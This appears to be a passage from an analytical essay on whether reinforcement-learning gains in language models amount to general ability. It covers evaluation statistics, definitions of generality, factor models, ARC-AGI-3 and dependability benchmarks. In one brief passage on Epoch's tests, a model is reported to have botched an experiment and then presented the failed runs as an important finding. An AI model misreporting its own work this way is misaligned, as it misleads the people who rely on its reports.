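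A gain can also look large because the experimenter measured the starting model badly. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs on each small test. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several mathematics tests. In the retest, Open-RS3 scored 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. Of the RL-trained models built on that starting model, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

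Hochlehnert and colleagues found substantial gains when RL started from models without instruction training, but some of these gains did not carry over to the next year's competition. The model LIMR scored 10 percentage points above its starting model on AIME 2024 and 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. They attribute such drops to overfitting, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so luck in the choice of problems could explain part of the difference. They also found that the same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

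Errors like these don't shrink as the number of tasks grows, and the usual formula leaves them out. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If a reported standard error is half what it should be, a gain that appears to be 2.5 standard errors is really 1.25.

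### Training only once

All the tests above compare particular models. A claim about a training method needs evidence that repeating the training would give a similar result, because the order of the examples and the model's own attempts during RL vary between training runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar mistake with agents, in which a significance test was valid for the two runs compared but could not establish that the methods behind them differed.

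Wang compared models whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On the question-answering benchmark nq, significant differences between these models were more common than the test would produce by chance, while on HellaSwag they were rarer. A significant difference between two models can therefore come from the seed alone, and how often this happens depends on the benchmark.

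Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that their result comes from one model and one training run. Nobody has measured how much results vary between runs of their method. If the standard deviation between runs were 3 pp, the standard error of the gain would rise from 1.4 to √(1.4² + 3²) = 3.3 pp, and the gain of 5.8 pp would fall from 4.0 standard errors to about 1.7. Testing the same trained model on thousands more tasks would barely reduce that error. Training three or four more copies would help far more, and would also show whether the working habits Ritchie and colleagues describe appear each time.

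## Generality: from several rising scores to ability as a whole

If a team trained several copies of a model in a code environment, and every copy scored higher on each of six or seven tests outside the training domain, the team would have shown that its method works, but not yet that the higher scores amount to general ability. The claim that they do is the sixth premise of the argument, and it depends on what "general" means. Researchers use the word in at least four ways, and each requires different evidence.

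| Meaning of "general" | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Good scores across a range of work that the tester defined in advance |
| A common factor | Scores in many areas that rise together when a developer trains in only one |
| Efficient learning | How little practice a model needs to become good at something unfamiliar |
| Dependable work | Complete, acceptable results on ordinary tasks, time after time |

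A model can be general in one of these ways without being general in the others. For example, a model trained on thousands of tasks in each of 50 occupations might do all 50 jobs well and still be slow to learn a new one.

### Breadth over a chosen range of work

Cheng and colleagues put "general agentic intelligence" in their title and support it mainly with results from six subjects outside programming. Mollick (2026) uses a much wider standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

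Two benchmarks show how much a measure of general ability depends on the choice of tasks. GDPval, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and the best models of the time were approaching the experts' quality. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark covers 11 fields in which they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at its launch. Both benchmarks aim to be broad, but GDPval suggests that models are close to expert level, while GDPx suggests that they are far from it. Much of that difference must come from how hard the tasks are.

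The choice of tasks also affects which model looks more general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor results in software engineering. But Fable 5.2 clearly beat it on a set of real office and research tasks described below.

An average can hide a serious gap. A model that scores 90% in ten fields and 0% in an eleventh has a higher average (82%) than one that scores 80% in all eleven. Most people would call the second model more general, so a paper that claims breadth should report the lowest scores as well as the average.

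### One agent in four competitions

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, provide an unusual example of breadth. They took an agent that operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and applied it to embodied AI, the study of agents that perceive and act in physical surroundings. They wrote programs that present embodied tasks on a screen, including one in which the agent presses keys to walk through a three-dimensional building. They entered four competitions at a 2026 computer vision conference, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash with the same harness throughout. The scores in the table use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

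| Competition | Task | Place | Score | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a scanned room to use, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav | Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.3 | not given |
| VLNVerse | Reach a place described in words | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

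These are good results for an agent that nobody had tuned for any of the competitions, but some of the skill came from the software. In both marking tasks, the agent pointed at an object and a specialist model traced its outline. One of the specialist models for OpenSUN3D had already been trained on the data set used for that competition's tasks.

Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that skills learned on software, such as precise clicking and exploration, carry over to embodied tasks. The competitions can't establish this, because they test only the finished agent. Google has not disclosed everything that went into Gemini's training, which may have included images of rooms or navigation tasks, and there was no version of Gemini without computer-use training for comparison. In their own comparison of interfaces, replacing the mouse and keyboard with text commands changed the agent's scores on practice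 versions of the four tasks by no more than 4 points. If clicking hardly matters to the result, a general ability to understand images and plan a route could explain the success equally well.

A smaller experiment trained Qwen3.5, an ordinary vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations of two robot-arm tasks. It succeeded in 56% of 1,000 new attempts, compared with 59% for a specialised robot model trained on the same demonstrations. With that many attempts, the 3-percentage-point gap could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can learn robot tasks from training on those tasks, which is in-domain learning.

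### A common factor behind the scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single general ability contributed to performance in all subjects. Researchers now look for something similar in AI models.

They start with a table of models and their scores on several tests. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, the scores are correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in exact step, and 0 means that one is no guide to the other. When all the correlations are high, one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the table:

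score on a test ≈ average score on that test + (weight of the test × the model's factor value)

The calculation finds the weights and factor values that best fit the scores. Each model's factor value then summarises how good the model is overall.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for 18 models in four kinds of simple task: mathematics and rule-following, reasoning and language, spatial tasks, and vision. The correlations between these categories range from 0.77 (mathematics with reasoning) to 0.98 (spatial tasks with vision), and a single factor accounts for about 90% of the variation once the categories are put on the same scale. But the 18 models include small, cheap ones that do badly at nearly everything. Among the nine best models, the correlations range from 0.27 to 0.85, so the factor mostly reflects the gap between strong and weak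 models and is less informative about differences between the leading ones. The leading models' scores are also closer together, so chance has more effect on the correlations between them.

Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is built on the same idea. It assumes that each model has one level of capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

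expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model 12 points above it should score 77%. The formula can be used to compare models that took different tests. But it assumes that models have a single underlying capability, so the index is not evidence that such a capability exists.

The index also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, although Fable did better on software. By late October, Fable 5.1's score was also 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a two-point lead on the index means little.

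A single factor doesn't explain all the variation in the scores either. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) described a further pattern that it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to be better at agentic tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than their overall level would predict. This pattern would not exist if programming and mathematics depended only on one shared ability.

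### Why correlated scores do not show transfer

Even a very strong common factor would not show that training in one field improves the others. A developer might release three models in a row and, for each new model, buy more mathematics problems and, separately, more legal documents. If the models scored 50%, 60% and 70% in mathematics and 40%, 50% and 60% in law, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even if neither kind of training improved scores in the other field.

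Developers improve models in many fields at once. They also make models larger, train them on more text and let them reason for longer, all of which can raise every score. A factor calculated from the scores of finished models combines these causes. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that people's test scores can all correlate without any general ability behind them, if each test draws on many small abilities and the sets of abilities overlap.

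To find out whether training on code raises a common factor, an experimenter has to change one model's training and keep everything else the same. If the factor rises, scores should rise on all the tests, with the largest gains on the tests with the largest weights. In the controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues, training on code didn't produce this pattern, and even the scores on two tests of short programs moved in opposite directions. The office training by Ritchie and colleagues comes closer to the pattern, since all the reported scores rose. But every benchmark involved tools, so a narrower factor, such as skill at using tools, would also explain the result.

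### Learning something unfamiliar

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea that skill measures intelligence, however many skills there are. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. The definition takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it received and how far the new tasks were from that experience. In simplified form:

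intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Chollet argues that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill by writing in the necessary knowledge, or by supplying training data until the system has seen nearly every situation that matters. Suppose two agents both win 80% of their matches at a new card game, but one has practised 100,000 similar games and the other has practised ten. By Chollet's definition, the second agent is much more intelligent, because it reached the same skill with far less experience.

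The objection applies to claims about code environments. If a developer adds 10,000 programming tasks, 5,000 office tasks and 5,000 science tasks, and scores rise in all three fields, the model may have learned three separate skills rather than a general ability. Gains across more fields would not answer the objection, because the developer can pay for training tasks in those fields too.

Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure ability that is hard to improve just by spending more money. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

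In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which the model achieved with a special adapter. The same model scored 62.7% in the standard harness. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch that AGI was here.

According to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, the disputed adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio considers this reasonable if OpenAI's products do the same for ordinary users, but objects that OpenAI compared the 99.9% score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. It also reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that it did not prove general intelligence.

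A good argument for the adapter is that the model's weights do not change during a game, so anything it learns about the rules has to stay in its context. An agent that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the rules again, and its score then measures forgetting as well as learning. A human player would also do badly under that condition. The 99.9% score is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn the rules of these games while playing. To show how much better it is at this than older models, a tester would have to run them all with the same adapter.

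The efficiency of the learning, in Chollet's sense, is harder to judge because his formula divides by prior knowledge and experience. A developer can write thousands of practice games in the same style, giving a model a great deal of relevant experience before the test. Without a record of the training, outsiders can measure how well the model played but not how much preparation it needed, so Chollet's own test is open to the objection he raised against other tests.

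An experiment on code environments could avoid this problem, because the experimenter controls the added training. The experimenter would train one copy of a model on code, leave another unchanged, then give both an unfamiliar kind of work and count the practice tasks each needed to reach, say, 80%. If the code-trained copy needed 40 and the other needed 100, the training would have made the model a faster learner. The studies by Cheng, Mehta and Ritchie and their colleagues report scores on fixed tests, which don't measure how quickly a model learns. A model might start a new kind of work at the same score as it would have without the code training and still learn it more quickly.

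### Work that people would accept

For an employer, the most useful definition of general ability may be that a model can take over ordinary tasks without anyone having to fix the results. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Each task had a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

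Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues at Epoch stress that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result and that the models may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean the work was two-thirds finished. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Work like this could fully meet a requirement to run the experiment and report results, even though its main conclusion was wrong.

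The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. One would expect this if developers train mostly on work that a program can check, but it could also be that judgement tasks are harder.

In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% on this one organisation's real work, although the two have nearly the same overall score at the top of Epoch's benchmark index.

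The gap is large, but there are only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error would be 25 ÷ √11, or about 7.5 points, and the gap would be a little over two standard errors. The tasks also come from a single research group, so the result might be different at a law firm or a hospital. And the score doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do, because Epoch had already removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually completed acceptably.

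Results on longer projects are similar. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks that simulate several weeks of office work, with thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time but since replaced by newer ones, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

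### Easy questions, asked again and again

Dependable work also requires a model to succeed every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four, and within each family the names, layout or wording change but the skill and difficulty stay the same.

Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated pass^k, the chance that k attempts are all correct. (Pass@k, by contrast, needs only one correct attempt.) With n attempts, of which c are correct:

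pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If a model gets five of six attempts right, its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%, but its pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The score for a whole family is the product of the pass^4 values of its four questions, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | Four attempts at each of four questions |
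|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on whole families. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt and 29.4 points on whole families.

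Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that lacked the underlying skill should fail most of the questions in a family. Inferring an ability from a benchmark is therefore risky, because a model that solves three versions of an easy problem perfectly may still fail the fourth.

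These results do not show that the models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so errors are more common here than on easy questions in general. People, working with pen and paper, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Each person saw a question only once, so we don't know how people would have done over 16 answers. Vision errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so an agent that works only with text and code would meet fewer of these problems.

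The two tests of dependability rank the leading models in opposite orders. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% on the easy questions, against 73.7% for Fable 5.2, but only 65% on Epoch's tasks, against 82% for Fable 5.2. Consistency on short questions and good judgement over a long piece of work are evidently different qualities, so a developer who claims that training has made a model more dependable needs to test both.

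### General ability or wide training?

The best argument for taking broad gains at face value is that people have only ever observed general ability through success at many different things. Teachers and employers infer it in people this way, even when those people went to school. Leading models now do well in mathematics, programming, office work and simulated buildings, often with the same weights and the same simple harness, which is what we would expect to see if general ability were growing. Wide training may also be how a system acquires general ability, since a model that practises enough different tasks will do better by learning what they share than by learning each one separately. The office-trained model that began running more software tests is a small example of this shared learning.

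The opposing argument is that wide training would produce the same scores without any such shared ability. If a developer trains a model on 100 kinds of work, it will score well on 100 kinds of test. The scores will correlate because each new model gets more training in all of them. The model will also do well in many competitions, because most tasks that people think of testing are close to something in its training. This explanation also accounts for the uneven results. Scores should be strong where tasks are plentiful and easy to check, as in coding, and weaker where good examples are scarce, as in research judgement.

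Testing a model on work left out of its training can help distinguish the two accounts. An experimenter could train copies of one model on 1, 5 and 20 kinds of work, giving each copy the same total number of tasks and excluding, for example, all contract review. If the score on contract review rises steadily as the training becomes more varied, the model is learning something that the different kinds of work share. If the score rises only when the training includes a close neighbour, such as checking insurance claims, wide coverage is the better explanation.

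Bai and colleagues' harness experiment was a small version of this test. Its result falls between the two predictions, because training in varied harnesses helped much more in new harnesses built from the same parts than in Claude Code.
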